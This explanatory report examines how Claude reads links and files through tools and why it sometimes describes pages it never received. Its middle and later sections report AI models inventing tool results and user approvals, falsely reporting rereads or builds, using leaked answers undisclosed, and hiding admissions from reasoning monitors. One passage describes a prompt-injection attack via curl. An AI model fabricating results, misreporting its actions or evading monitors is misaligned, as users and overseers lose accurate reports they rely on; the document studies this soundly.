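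|---|---|---|
| Blocks Claude-User | 11 | The Guardian, CNN, Amazon UK |
| Partly blocks Claude-User | 1 | eBay UK |
| Has a blanket rule for all bots | 4 | Reuters, Reddit |
| Blocks only the training bot | 7 | BBC, Financial Times |
| Has no rule naming Claude | 11 | Wikipedia, Booking.com |
| Allows all three bots | 1 | MoneySavingExpert |

If the blanket rules count as restrictions, 16 of the 35 sites (46%) restrict the bot that would fetch a pasted link. Saxton chose the sites by hand, so the figure doesn't describe the web as a whole, but these are the kinds of sites people often ask about.

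A robots.txt file lists what a site's owner doesn't want bots to fetch, but other software has to enforce it. The developers' tool enforces it by returning `url_not_allowed`. Claude Code was less consistent in Saxton's tests. It fetched a page from Amazon, whose file disallows Claude-User, and got back code with no product text. It couldn't fetch from the BBC, whose file disallows only the training bot, because Anthropic's own blocklist prevented it.

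Some sites enforce their rules themselves. CNN's server, for example, returned an error to Claude but a normal page to an ordinary request. According to *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, WebFetch requests come from the user's own computer, but a server can identify them because they carry the name Claude-User.

Bot checks can be harder for Claude to recognize. Booking.com has no rule against Claude, but its page came back blank. When Saxton sent a direct request, the site's firewall returned a bot challenge instead of the page. Skyscanner, which depends on JavaScript, returned a heading on an otherwise empty page. Claude received no error code in such cases, so it had to work out from the text that the content was missing. It did this in rhyannonjoy's test with the tutorial. A heading may make missing content harder to notice, because Claude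 can invent a summary based on it.

Redirects can also leave Claude without the page. If an address redirects to a different site, WebFetch doesn't follow the redirect but returns a short text that gives both addresses. Claude then has to make another call to get the page. If it doesn't, it has only the two addresses, even though no tool has reported an error. Very slow pages used to leave WebFetch hanging, but since September 2026 the fetch fails if the page hasn't finished downloading within five minutes, according to Anthropic (2026).

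### Incomplete and outdated text

A tool can also return real text from the right page but cut it short. *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Raw*, from rhyannonjoy's Agent Ecosystem Testing project, reports measurements made by a program that examined the fetched text, not by asking Claude about it. One short documentation page came back as 25,925 characters, of which the first 21,009 were menus, links and other material before the first heading. A version in Markdown, a simple text format, had 6,024 characters and reached its heading after 314. A site's menus can therefore use up a tool's length limit and cut off an article that would have fit on its own.

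The project also infers that the tool has an undocumented default limit, because a long page broke off after 20,696 characters even though the tester had set no limit. This evidence is weak because the short page was longer than 20,696 characters and came back without any reported cut. The long page also appears to be the tutorial that needs JavaScript, so the tool may have reached the end of what the server sent.

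Asking Claude how much it received is not a good way to settle such questions. It estimated the short page at about 13,700 characters in one run and 14,200 in another, little more than half its measured length.

Newer versions of the developers' tool let Claude write code that filters a page before its text enters the context window. This saves tokens, but Claude sees only what the filter kept. If it searches a contract for the word "penalty", it may never see a clause on "liquidated damages".

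Cached copies are the hardest case, because the text can be complete and correctly fetched but still wrong. Anthropic's web fetch tool stores pages and may return an old version. In Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the* (2026), a developer asked Claude about the limits for a new type of table in Slack, the workplace chat service. Claude answered 101 rows and 10,000 characters. Slack's documentation listed 201 rows and 20,000 characters, but Claude gave the same wrong answer in repeated attempts with different models.

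The developer concluded that a cached page was the most likely cause, though the article doesn't include the stored text that would prove it. If so, Claude accurately reported what it read, but the copy was out of date. Developers can turn off caching with the `use_cache` setting, but Classmethod found no way to do so in the chat app. WebFetch keeps its copies for only 15 minutes by default, so it should be less prone to this problem.

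### In Claude Code, another model reads the page

In Claude Code, Claude does not see the full text of most pages. It supplies an address and a question, and a separate model call reads the page and returns an answer. In October 2025 Shilkov found that the reader was Haiku 3.5, a small, fast model, and that the software cut long pages to 100 KB before passing them on. In many setups, Claude Code now has a dedicated helper agent for this job, which also runs on a Haiku model by default.

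Anthropic's *Tools reference* called this arrangement "lossy by design" and warned that an answer may omit something only because the question didn't ask about it. Suppose Claude asks why the Larkmouth council rejected the tram plan, and the user later wants to know how each councillor voted. Claude has an explanation but no list of votes, so it needs to fetch the page again and ask about the votes.

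"I read the article" is not quite true if Claude received only a smaller model's answer about it. Many users won't care about the difference when the answer is right, and Saxton found that every figure in an answer about a short pricing page was correct. But Claude can't see the smaller model's mistakes. If that model gets an empty page and invents its contents, Claude may repeat them in good faith.

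Dachary Carey, who has tested how coding agents read the web, found a page from which the reader received only CSS, the code that controls its appearance. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Methodology* explains that this problem doesn't occur with the developers' tool, which puts the page directly into Claude's context window.

Before version 2.1.212 of Claude Code, if Anthropic's service was overloaded while the second model was reading a page, Claude could receive the text of the error message as though it were the page's content. Anthropic has fixed this, and Claude Code now retries and returns an error if the fetch still fails. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.227* (2026) dates that later version to 10 August 2026, so the fix is fairly recent.

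Claude can bypass the second model by downloading the raw page with a command-line program such as curl, but that model also helps protect Claude from malicious instructions hidden in a page. Saxton cites a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which WebFetch failed, Claude fetched the page with curl, and the page tricked it into running an attacker's code. The attack worked up to 80% of the time in a small number of trials.

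### Opening a file

Scanned PDFs are probably a weak point when Claude's apps convert an upload. A scan consists of photographs of pages, often with no text that software can extract. Claude should be able to read a short scan from the page images, but it doesn't get the images for a PDF of more than 100 pages. A 150-page scanned contract could reach Claude as an almost empty document unless the app runs text recognition first.

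Conversion can also scramble a document. One program that Saxton tried for turning PDFs into Markdown split a table of results so that names and scores no longer shared a row. The program was not Anthropic's converter, but any model given such a file could match names with the wrong scores, even though none were missing or incorrect.

In Claude Code, Claude opens files itself with a tool called Read. Most of its failures are explicit, according to Anthropic:

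| File | What Claude receives |
|---|---|
| Text file of more than 25,000 tokens | The first part and a "PARTIAL view" notice |
| Text file of more than 256 KB | An error with advice to read a portion |
| Empty file | A notice that the file exists but is empty |
| PDF of more than 10 pages | Up to 20 pages per call, or an error if the program that renders pages is missing |
| Large image | Often a smaller copy, in which fine detail may be lost |
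| Excel workbook or ZIP archive | A refusal that suggests another way to read it |
| Excel workbook that the user mentions with an @ sign | The file's path but not its contents |

(Newer versions let Claude ask for a large text file in one go.)

The last row is much like the case of a pasted link. Claude could guess a good deal about a workbook from a path such as `2026/berlin-office/layoffs-q3.xlsx`, and the user has every reason to think that Claude can see the file. A long PDF carries a different risk, because Claude could stop reading a 40-page report after page 20 without any tool having failed.

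Claude Code also keeps track of which files Claude has read. Older models, including Opus 4.6, cannot edit an existing file until they have read it, and a partial view does not count. Anthropic has relaxed the rule for newer models. The rule never applied to summaries, but it shows that software can check whether Claude has read a file instead of relying on Claude to report it accurately.

A failed search can be more misleading than a failed read. Before version 2.1.208, Claude Code's file search returned "No files found" when it rejected a badly written query, even if the files contained the text. Claude could then report in good faith that a contract didn't mention penalties when it did.

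### Marker words

Carey's Agent Reading Test checks which parts of a web page reach an agent. It puts distinctive strings, called canary tokens, in places that fetching tools often miss, such as behind tabs or far down a long page. An agent might guess from a URL that a page is about databases, but it can't guess an arbitrary string, so if it reports one, that part of the page must have reached it. skybrian-links' *Designing an agent reading test* (2026) reproduces parts of Carey's explanation of the test.

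The agent does ordinary reading tasks, a scoring form compares the markers it reports with the correct list, and a person judges the remaining answers. Carey chose this design because agents tended to say yes when shown the scoring criteria and asked whether they had met them. They also tried harder when they recognized a test. The test has ten tasks and 20 points, 16 of them for markers. Which markers are missing is more informative than the total, because one agent may lose everything behind tabs and another everything after a certain length.

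In Claude Code, the second model may have read the marker and left it out of its answer, so a missing marker does not prove that nothing read the page. A low score also does not mean that the agent made things up, since an agent that honestly reported an empty page would lose the same points.

This matters for the best-known scores, which Paweł Huryn posted on social media. According to gu-log's *Your Agent Isn't Dumb*, Claude Code scored 7 out of 25 with WebFetch and 19 out of 25 with agent-browser, a tool that controls a real browser. gu-log notes that nobody has independently verified these scores. The test Carey describes also has 20 points, not 25. Huryn may have used a different version, but until that is clear, the scores are only anecdotal. It is believable that Claude Code did better with agent-browser, because a real browser runs JavaScript.

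gu-log concludes that when an agent hallucinates about a page, the problem is usually that it couldn't see the page. But this only explains why Claude lacks the text, not why it would describe the page anyway. Claude could have answered that the page came back empty.

Users can use Carey's method on their own files. Someone with a long report could type a nonsense word at the end of its last page, upload the report and ask Claude for the last word. A correct answer shows that Claude can access the end of the file. But if Claude has a search tool, it may find the word without reading the rest of the report.

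### Checking quotations

Saxton mainly advises asking Claude for the exact sentence behind every number, date or claim, along with its address, and having Claude mark a figure as unverified if it can't find a supporting sentence. The user can then search the page for the sentence. If Claude had invented a councillor's remark about the Larkmouth tram, the search would find nothing. For a long list of quotations, a short program can compare each one with a saved copy of the text. The program should ignore differences in spacing and between straight and curly quotation marks, or it will reject genuine quotations.

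The web fetch tool can also attach citations to Claude's statements, giving a passage from the fetched text and its position. Citations are off by default, but developers can turn them on. In Claude Code's terminal, a user can press Ctrl+O to see what Claude asked about a page and the answer it got. This check is useful because Claude sometimes invents a result that no tool returned.

A matching quotation doesn't prove that Claude opened the page, read all of it or understood it. The quotation could come from the first paragraph of a page that was cut off after the second, so it helps to ask for a sentence from near the end as well. Claude may also know a famous passage from training or have seen the sentence in a search result. It can quote the report of a 9–6 vote correctly but still mix up the two sides. Claims that something is absent from a page are even harder to check, because there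 is no sentence to quote.

The result of checking a quotation also depends on which text it is compared with. In the Slack case, a quotation of the old limits would probably have matched the cached copy, and only the live page would have revealed the mistake. But the live page may not show everything that Claude received. In Saxton's tests, every extraction program kept text hidden from human readers, such as white letters on a white background. Claude could quote such text accurately even though the user would not see it on the page.

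Finally, a quotation that doesn't match the page may have been shortened or reworded before it reached Claude, rather than invented. When Shilkov inspected Claude Code, the second model had instructions to keep quotations to 125 characters, which is shorter than an ordinary 25-word sentence, and to reword everything else. The user would need to look at the second model's answer to see where the wording changed.

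## Reports of invented results from Claude with tools

Claude Code can make several tool calls at once, for example to run a test, search a folder and read two files. In the spring of 2026, one failed command could make the program cancel the rest of the batch, leaving Claude with a mix of real results, cancellation notices and blanks. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and within days users reported that it filled such blanks with invented results.

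### Batches that failed or had not finished

Two of these reports are issues 63538 and 63884 in the public repository where users report Claude Code bugs. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (yurukusa, 2026) summarizes both. In issue 63538, Claude Code had cancelled part of a batch of tool calls, or the results seemed empty, and the model made up the missing output and even an instruction from the user. In issue 63884, the model began reporting results while the calls were still running. The Prompt Shelf, a site about AI coding tools, adds that the model changed code based on those results and pushed it to the shared repository.

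An invented instruction can do more harm than an invented test result, because Claude may treat it as permission to act. Fable 5.1 later treated an invented approval as permission, quoting it although nobody had given it.

Opus 4.8 had done well on Anthropic's missing-tool prompts, but it had no tools at all in those tests. In these sessions, it had just requested a tool result and could predict roughly what that result would look like.

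Anthropic changed the software twice. In early May, according to release notes copied by Matins (2026), it stopped failed read-only commands from cancelling the others. On 2 June, in version 2.1.161, it did the same for failed shell commands in general, according to Ishikawa's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.161* (2026). Anthropic's own digest, *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026), lists this change among its smaller improvements and doesn't mention invented results.

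The cancellations probably gave the model more gaps to fill, but they don't explain why it filled them with invented results. Anthropic was repairing the cancellations before Opus 4.8 came out, so earlier models must have met the same gaps, yet these complaints cluster around Opus 4.8. Some users said the inventions stopped or became rarer when they went back to Opus 4.7. The reports also continued after the change of 2 June. *Two unrelated Claude Code Opus 4.8 failures hit the same week* (Yurukusa, 2026) cites one from 12 June, on version 2.1.173, in which the model claimed to have created a release on GitHub and edited files, although the logs contained no matching tool calls.

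Yurukusa found no announcement of a fix by that date and admits having no controlled test of Opus 4.7. The Prompt Shelf wrote in June that Anthropic had acknowledged two other problems with Opus 4.8, slow streaming and high token use, but not this one.

Both sources are secondhand and have weaknesses. The Prompt Shelf's links lead to the wrong repository. The two sources also give different figures for what looks like the same complaint about token use, with 46,312 tokens against a normal 12,000 to 15,000 in The Prompt Shelf and 46,433 against a normal 2,000 to 3,000 in Yurukusa. Yurukusa also sells a $19 handbook on false claims of success by Claude Code. The finer details deserve some caution, though these weaknesses don't make the underlying issues doubtful.

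The number of complaints is even less informative. By 3 June, issue 63538 had 15 reactions and issue 63884 had 11. A reaction is an emoji click, which may come from someone with the same problem or someone who merely sympathizes. The repository's numbering had passed 66,700 by mid-June, more than 3,000 entries after issue 63538. Like the early complaints about links, these counts can't be used to calculate a rate.

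### One night with Opus 4.8

The fullest first-hand account comes from therealjhuber, in _When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh*t Up_, a programmer who was building a web and phone app with two AI agents. Claude Code wrote the changes and OpenAI's Codex reviewed them. The programmer had used Opus 4.7 for about ten days and switched to Opus 4.8 when Anthropic announced it. The trouble began early on Saturday, 30 May. (A prompt injection is text planted in a file or web page to trick a model into obeying it.)

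| Time | What happened | What Claude wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 02:32 | Claude had sent two commands in one batch, one to read Codex's verdict and one to merge the change. Codex had blocked the change, but the merge went through. | It admitted the mistake. |
| 02:37 | Claude drafted a description of a follow-up change. | While reading an iOS build guide, it had come across a prompt injection about a setting in Git, the version-control program. The file itself was clean, and nothing had run. |
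| 02:39 | Claude searched for such text and found none. | It had invented the note. |
| 02:51 | The programmer had just asked whether Claude was OK. | A record of a Codex audit contained a prompt injection. How should it proceed? |
| 02:53 | The programmer chose to investigate, then asked whether the attack was real. Claude searched two audit files and found nothing. | "I hallucinated it. It is not real." |
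| 03:01 | Claude was writing a handover document, with orders not to hallucinate. A command had twice returned an empty list. | The command had returned a run of whole numbers from 404 to over 1,000. Claude then reread the document and retracted this. |

The last row is the clearest example of an invented result. Claude ran a command, got nothing back, and described a long and oddly specific output. The merge at 02:32 was a different kind of error because Claude acted before it could see the verdict but did not invent one.

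The invented attack harmed the programmer more because Claude also asked for a decision. The programmer picked an option in good faith and discovered the truth only because the story felt wrong. By then Claude had already retracted almost the same story once and had moved the attack from the build guide to an audit file. That change is easier to notice when the versions are side by side in a table than when working late at night.

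Claude said that when a command returned nothing, it sent more commands to force a result. yurukusa describes similar behavior in other sessions, where Claude sends trivial commands such as `echo alive` after an error, apparently to check whether the shell still works.

Claude wrote this account itself, which weakens it. The programmer had Claude tell the story of that night and pull the quotations from its own transcript, and Claude flagged one whose wording it could not verify. Anyone with the log could check the timestamps and quotations, but the post prints only extracts. It mentions no reply from Anthropic.

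Searching the audit files could also have missed text that Claude received, because Claude Code sometimes adds its own text to a file's contents before passing them to Claude. Rentier Digital traced a wave of refusals in April 2026 to three sentences that Claude Code attached to every file Claude read. Helper agents reported that they had received an instruction not to improve the code, and stopped work. A user who searched the file on disk would not have found those sentences and might have concluded that Claude had made them up. To find out what Claude received, one has to search the tool results in the log.

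Invention is still by far the most likely explanation in this case. The supposed attack was an instruction to set up a Git shortcut that skips safety checks. Anthropic's software had no reason to add that instruction, and Claude said it was in two different files.

### A flight price and a half-read file

Yurukusa describes a similar case with web content, a flight search in which Opus 4.8 quoted $891 per person, or $1,782 for two, before the search had returned. When the result arrived, the fare was about $645. Yurukusa calls the invented price roughly double the real one, but it was about 38% too high, close enough that nothing in the reply would have looked wrong to a traveler if the result had never arrived.

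There were also reports that Claude acknowledged this habit, promised to stop, and did it again in the next turn. Such a promise is therefore unreliable, at least within the same session.

In some cases Claude had made no tool call at all. According to Yurukusa, a user checked a session's raw log on 10 June and found no call to a tool Claude had claimed to use. The Prompt Shelf describes a build that Opus 4.8 called verified without running any build or test command. In another report, the model said tests now covered 95% of the code, up from 70%, but that figure appeared in no tool output. Some of the automated test runs it cited did not exist, which the user could discover by looking them up.

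The Prompt Shelf advises users to make Claude paste the raw output into its reply. This may help, because real output is long and messy, but issue 63538 was about a model inventing raw output. It is safer to look at the tool result itself or run the command again.

In a subtler version of the problem, Claude loads part of a file and reports having read it. *Claude's malicious compliance and normalization of deviance* describes a programmer's hook, an automatic instruction that Claude Code inserts from time to time. The hook told Claude to reread a file of coding rules and then write "I reread CLAUDE2.md". Claude called the right tool on the right file, but limited the number of lines it loaded to 30, then 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10. Each time it reported having reread the file, though 30 lines were only about a fifth of it.

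The programmer didn't notice at first because a quick look at the session showed a successful read of the correct file. The line limit was in the call's parameters. Claude traced the habit to a time when the hook had fired twice in a row. Claude had read the whole file the first time and only part of it the second time.

This case is milder than a summary of an unopened file, because the user had dictated the sentence and Claude may still have had the full text in its context window from the earlier reading. But the claim was misleading, since a user who reads "I reread CLAUDE2.md" will assume that Claude read past line 10. The post doesn't clearly name the model, though it calls Fable 5 Anthropic's newest, which dates the post to June 2026 or later. It replaces the real coding rules with a story about a peanut allergy, so readers can't tell what harm, if any, the short readings did.

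### What a log can settle

Claude Code normally saves each session on the user's computer as a JSONL file, a text file with one record per line. The records include Claude's tool calls and their results in order, so a user can compare what Claude reported with what it had received by that point.

| What the log shows | What this establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No call before the claim | Claude had no result from that tool | Whether Claude tried to make a call and the software discarded it |
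| The claim, and then the result | The claim did not come from that result | Whether Claude had the information from somewhere else |
| A call for part of a file | Claude loaded only those lines at that point | Whether it still had the rest from an earlier reading |
| An empty or cancelled result | The call supplied no content | Why the result was empty |
| The full text in the result | Claude received the page or file | Whether Claude described it correctly |

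The first row may explain the missing call of 10 June. Opus 4.8 sometimes wrote tool calls so badly formed that Claude Code discarded them, and a related complaint, issue 62123, had more than 60 reactions. If Claude Code discarded a call on 10 June, Claude did try to use the tool but still had no result to report.

A log can also be missing. According to Anthropic, sessions started from the terminal inside VS Code, a code editor, did not save transcripts before 9 June 2026. Some users therefore had no record of their sessions during the weeks when these complaints were increasing.

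Even a complete log needs careful reading, because a successful Read call may not have returned the file's text. Until 3 November, if a file had not changed since Claude last read it, the Read tool could return a short notice that the file was unchanged, and the text would appear only earlier in the log. If Claude Code had meanwhile summarized that part of the conversation to save room, Claude could have been left with only the notice and a summary. Since November, the tool has returned the text every time.

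The saved record may also differ from what the model received. Anthropic investigated complaints that Claude Code had become forgetful and was choosing odd tools, and found a software fault. After a session had been idle for a while, the program began discarding Claude's earlier reasoning with every request. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the program discarded even the reasoning from the current turn, so Claude continued without a record of why it had started. From the outside, this fault would be hard to distinguish from carelessness by the model.

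### What changed from the years without tools

Before Claude's apps could open links, anyone could tell without a log that Claude's claim to have read a page from its link alone was false. Once Claude had tools, the same claim could be true in one session and false in another, depending on a single tool call. Reports from this later period are harder to judge without a record of the session, and a record makes them much more convincing.

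The inventions have also changed. In the Claude Code cases, the model guessed what a command would return rather than what a page said, and it could then act on the guess. Unlike an invented news summary, which misleads its reader, an invented test result can put faulty code into a product before anyone reads anything.

Users of chat apps have gained less from this. *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts* raises the question of how anyone can know that a model searched when it writes "According to my search". It reports 148 experiments on five models, run partly to look for false claims of tool use. Qwen3 did badly, while the Llama models and Kimi K2 passed. None of these is a Claude model, but the contrast suggests that giving a model tools does not inevitably lead to such claims.

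Failed uploads are especially hard to document because the user has a fluent analysis and usually no record of the empty file. A complaint about one would look much like the complaints from 2023. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) presents an essay by Claude about such uploads. The essay is plausible as a general account, but Claude's authorship does not make it evidence of what happened in any particular chat.

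## Confabulation or a false report of Claude's own actions

A session log can show that Claude never received a page it described, but not why Claude described it. Claude may have confabulated, mistaking an invented page for one it had read. Or it may have misreported what it had done, which people would call lying in a human assistant. In the first case, the model needs to get better at noticing when it doesn't have a page. If it noticed and described the page anyway, it probably needs different rewards.

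### Confabulation, lies and bullshit

To confabulate is to give a false account without intending to deceive and without noticing that it is false. The term comes from clinical practice, and in *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) describes Henry, who has memory problems caused by brain damage. Henry has been married for 30 years but tells a questioner that it has been four months. Asked how he can already have four children, he replies that they are adopted, which is also false. His claim about the marriage is a primary confabulation, and the story he adds to defend it is a secondary one. Henry believes both. According to Bortolotti, someone who knowingly reports an untruth is not confabulating but engaged in "a form of lying or deceit".

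Bortolotti prefers to define confabulation by missing evidence rather than by falsehood, because a person without the relevant evidence can still be right by accident. Claude, for example, might guess from the link alone that the Larkmouth protesters objected to the cost, and be right.

A lie, in the usual philosophical sense, is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to believe. In a passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt writes that lies misrepresent the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them, while a bullshitter may get the facts right but tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to. A student might do this, for example, by bluffing through a seminar on a novel they haven't read.

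Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to ChatGPT in 2024. They call speech "soft" bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth, and "hard" bullshit if the speaker also means to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. They argue that it either has no intentions, and so doesn't intend to tell the truth, or intends to sound like a person. They are more cautious in arguing that it also produces the hard kind, because that depends on disputed views about whether a program can intend anything.

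Frankfurt's description fits an invented summary fairly well. The summary may be accurate about the tram, but it presents a guess as the result of reading. Indifference fits current Claude models less well, because they usually point out that an attachment is missing, while an indifferent system would write a summary whether or not the article was there. Hicks and colleagues could answer that training has made "I don't see an attachment" the more convincing reply. That may be true, but the theory would then fit honest and invented replies equally well and couldn't explain why Claude gives one or the other.

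The main argument for "confabulation" is that it requires fewer assumptions about the model. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that "hallucination" implies perception and perhaps consciousness. A model confabulates when it produces incorrect details without recognizing them as incorrect, so people can use the term without deciding whether the model cares about truth. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that the word better conveys a lack of malicious intent.

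This last advantage is a drawback here, because the dispute is about whether Claude misleads people knowingly. The human comparison also brings back some of the assumptions that Smith and colleagues wanted to avoid, since Henry sincerely believes his story. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* finds that human and model confabulation are alike mainly in behavior, such as filling gaps coherently, and not in the underlying mechanism. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, even metaphorically.

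*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives a narrower, testable definition of "confabulation" as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked repeatedly what a cancer drug targets might name the right protein variant in some answers and a wrong one in others. The paper separates such errors from cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward.

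Suppose we send Claude the Larkmouth link 20 times with no fetching tool, and it invents a summary each time. The vote might be 9–6 in one reply and 8–7 in the next, so the vote count would be a confabulation in this sense. But all 20 replies might imply that Claude had read the article. That claim would be wrong but not arbitrary, so it would need a more systematic explanation.

### What the constitution asks of Claude

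In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses at several stages of training and calls "the final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview against the constitution, it described the honesty it was looking for as being "truthful, calibrated, non-deceptive, non-manipulative, and free of epistemic cowardice". Under the constitution, Claude should also be open about its own reasoning, and deliberately creating a false impression counts as deception even if every statement is technically true.

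Calibration matters most for claims about an article's content. If Claude has seen only the headline and writes that the tram would have cost £40 million, it states a guess with far more confidence than the headline can justify. Claude could avoid this by writing "The article probably mentions the cost" instead.

Calibration helps less with claims about access. Claude has no good reason to be 70% sure that it read an article, because the text either is in the conversation or isn't. "I've read the article" is a statement by Claude about itself, so truthfulness and openness apply directly. The rule on false impressions covers the more common implied claim, such as a summary that begins "The article reports". An invented summary misleads the user whether or not Claude knew that it had no article, but it breaks this rule only if Claude knew, because the rule concerns impressions that Claude creates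 on purpose.

Claude can also give a false impression of what it has read by not mentioning a source. In one test, Anthropic left the solution to a coding task in the files, for example in an earlier change that someone had reversed. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user. This is the reverse of claiming to have read a missing page, but either could leave a user wrong about where the answer came from.

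These norms describe what Anthropic wants. The company itself warns readers to keep in mind the gap between its intentions and Claude's actual behavior.

### Can Claude tell that it hasn't read the page?

The best argument for treating access claims as misrepresentation is that Claude doesn't need knowledge of the world to get them right. It needs a source to know how many Larkmouth councillors voted against the tram, but it can know whether it called a tool because the call and its result would be in the context window, along with the article's text. Henry's brain damage has cut him off from the facts about his marriage, while Claude usually has a complete record of the conversation as it writes. The comparison between them is therefore weak on memory loss, the point that would most excuse Claude.

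The argument shows that Claude has the information, but not that it uses it. Hong and Quan's probes could detect a blank image in every model they examined, including models that went on to describe it. Long conversations make misreading more likely, and the app may have replaced the relevant part with a summary. If Claude misreads its context, we would also expect some errors that make it look less capable, and it has made such errors, such as denying that it had web access while using it.

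The other objection is that "I've read the article" may be a stock phrase, like "I hope this email finds you well". A model that has learned from readers' comments on articles will produce the phrase too, and may do so without examining itself.

People aren't always reliable about their own actions either. Bortolotti recounts an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair on the far right, but when the researchers asked why, they mentioned qualities such as softness or color, which are common reasons for choosing stockings. Similarly, a model asked how it wrote a summary could reply that it read the article and picked out the main points, because that is how people normally write summaries.

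Both objections are reasons not to call the claim a lie, but the claim is still false. An inspector who stamps "checked" on every crate out of habit may not be lying, but the stamps on unopened crates are still false. Similarly, a log is enough to establish that Claude gave a false report of its own actions, but calling the report a lie requires further evidence that Claude in some sense registered the truth and wrote something else.

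### Four cases

Confusion is the most plausible explanation when Claude has no tool for opening links. If it writes a summary from the link alone, the invented details fit the definition of confabulation, provided that Claude hasn't noticed that it never saw the page. "I've read the article" is still a false report, but the only evidence against it in the context window is that the article isn't there. An instruction such as "You cannot open URLs" would make the mistake much harder to excuse.

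A clear error message after a failed fetch leaves less room for confusion. If Claude then writes "I opened the article, and it reports a 9–6 vote", it contradicts a record that is probably only a few lines up. Misrepresentation is most plausible in cases like this, though Claude could still miss an error message among a dozen other results. Models in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* reported failures honestly when an error marked them, so false claims may also be less common after a clear error than after a silent failure.

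In Claude Code, Claude may mistake another model's answer about a page for the page itself. It made a real call and received a real result, so "I read the article" is then a fairly ordinary overstatement, like saying you have read a report when you have read only its summary. Claude is more responsible for claiming access if it was told in the tool's description that another model does the reading.

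An invented tool result is the hardest kind of false report to explain as a stock phrase. A model that writes a database query followed by a made-up result of "48,213 rows" has made a false statement and fabricated evidence for it. But Claude may later take the number for a real record, so repeating it could be an honest mistake even if inventing it was a misrepresentation. Software can reduce the confusion by marking real results in a way the model can't imitate.

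### Hallucination at Anthropic, deception at OpenAI

Anthropic categorizes missing inputs under hallucination and scores user deception separately in its audit. But it also explains in the Mythos Preview card what "an honest model" should do when a file or tool is missing, so it evidently considers the model's response a matter of honesty too.

Another test in that card comes closer to separating the two. Anthropic asked about made-up concepts both directly ("Does X exist?") and in questions that assumed X was real ("How is X typically applied?"). A model that rejected X in the direct question but accepted it in the other counted as dishonest, because it appeared to know that X was made up. The same method would work for attachments. One could ask Claude "Is there a PDF in this conversation?" and, in a separate copy of the conversation, "Summarize the attached PDF". The missing-context prompts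 include only the second kind of request, so they can't distinguish a model that fails to notice that something is missing from one that notices and goes along with the user anyway.

OpenAI lists its removed-image test under deception, which it defines in the GPT-5 system card as a reply in which the model "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took". The definition doesn't mention intent. A confident answer about a missing chart would meet this definition because it implies that the model looked at the chart. The table gives the share of replies that OpenAI classed as deceptive.

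| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the model can't remove | 47% | 17% |
| Questions that need browsing, with a broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Chart questions with the images removed | 87% | 9% |

The broken browser is the closest of these to a link that Claude can't open. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on similar situations by disabling tools or making them return errors, removing important material from requests, and rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. The results suggest that such rewards help, but they don't show whether o3 knew it was making things up.

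OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), on GPT-5.2, keeps the removed-image test under "Deception" but describes the model as willing to "hallucinate answers". GPT-5.2 did this more than earlier models, partly because some prompts demanded a strict format such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows that instruction can't explain that the chart is missing. It may be putting the instruction ahead of candor, but answering "7" is hardly the same as describing how it studied the chart. Claude could have the same problem in a developer's product that accepts only a filled-in summary field. A good design would include a way to report that no text arrived.

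In March 2026 OpenAI was still running these tests as tests for deceptive behavior. If Claude and ChatGPT gave the same unsupported description of a missing chart for the same reason, Anthropic would call it a hallucination and OpenAI would call it deception. We therefore can't use the companies' labels to determine how the two models differ.

OpenAI's label draws more attention to the false claim of access, which the word "hallucination" tends to hide. Anthropic's separate scores are better for studying motive, as long as the judge has some evidence of it.

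### Evidence from visible reasoning

If a model's visible reasoning includes "I can't open this link" and the reply begins "The article reports", confusion is not a good explanation. The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* describes such a case from 2024. OpenAI researchers asked the model o1-preview for a brownie recipe with online references. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged that it could not access URLs, but it did not tell the user. Opus 5 did something similar with a puzzle about folding a cube. It treated the answer as a guess in its reasoning, then described looking at the diagram in its reply.

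OpenAI has used models' visible reasoning to look for deception in ordinary use. An automated monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of GPT-5's in a large set of conversations representative of real use. On a separate set of examples with known answers, 81% of the replies it flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive ones. The reported rate for GPT-5.2 was 1.6%. OpenAI counts lying about what tools returned or which tools ran as deception, but it also counts overconfidence and invented citations, so none of these figures measures how often models falsely claim access.

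The absence of an admission in the reasoning proves much less. A model may leave it out, and models are getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 difficult questions along with instructions about its reasoning, such as not to mention a certain keyword. The model followed these instructions more successfully than any earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI based this largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. A user who pastes a link isn't asking Claude to hide anything, so the problem may be smaller in ordinary chats, but reasoning without an admission is no longer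 strong evidence that Claude made an honest mistake.

### What Claude does when questioned

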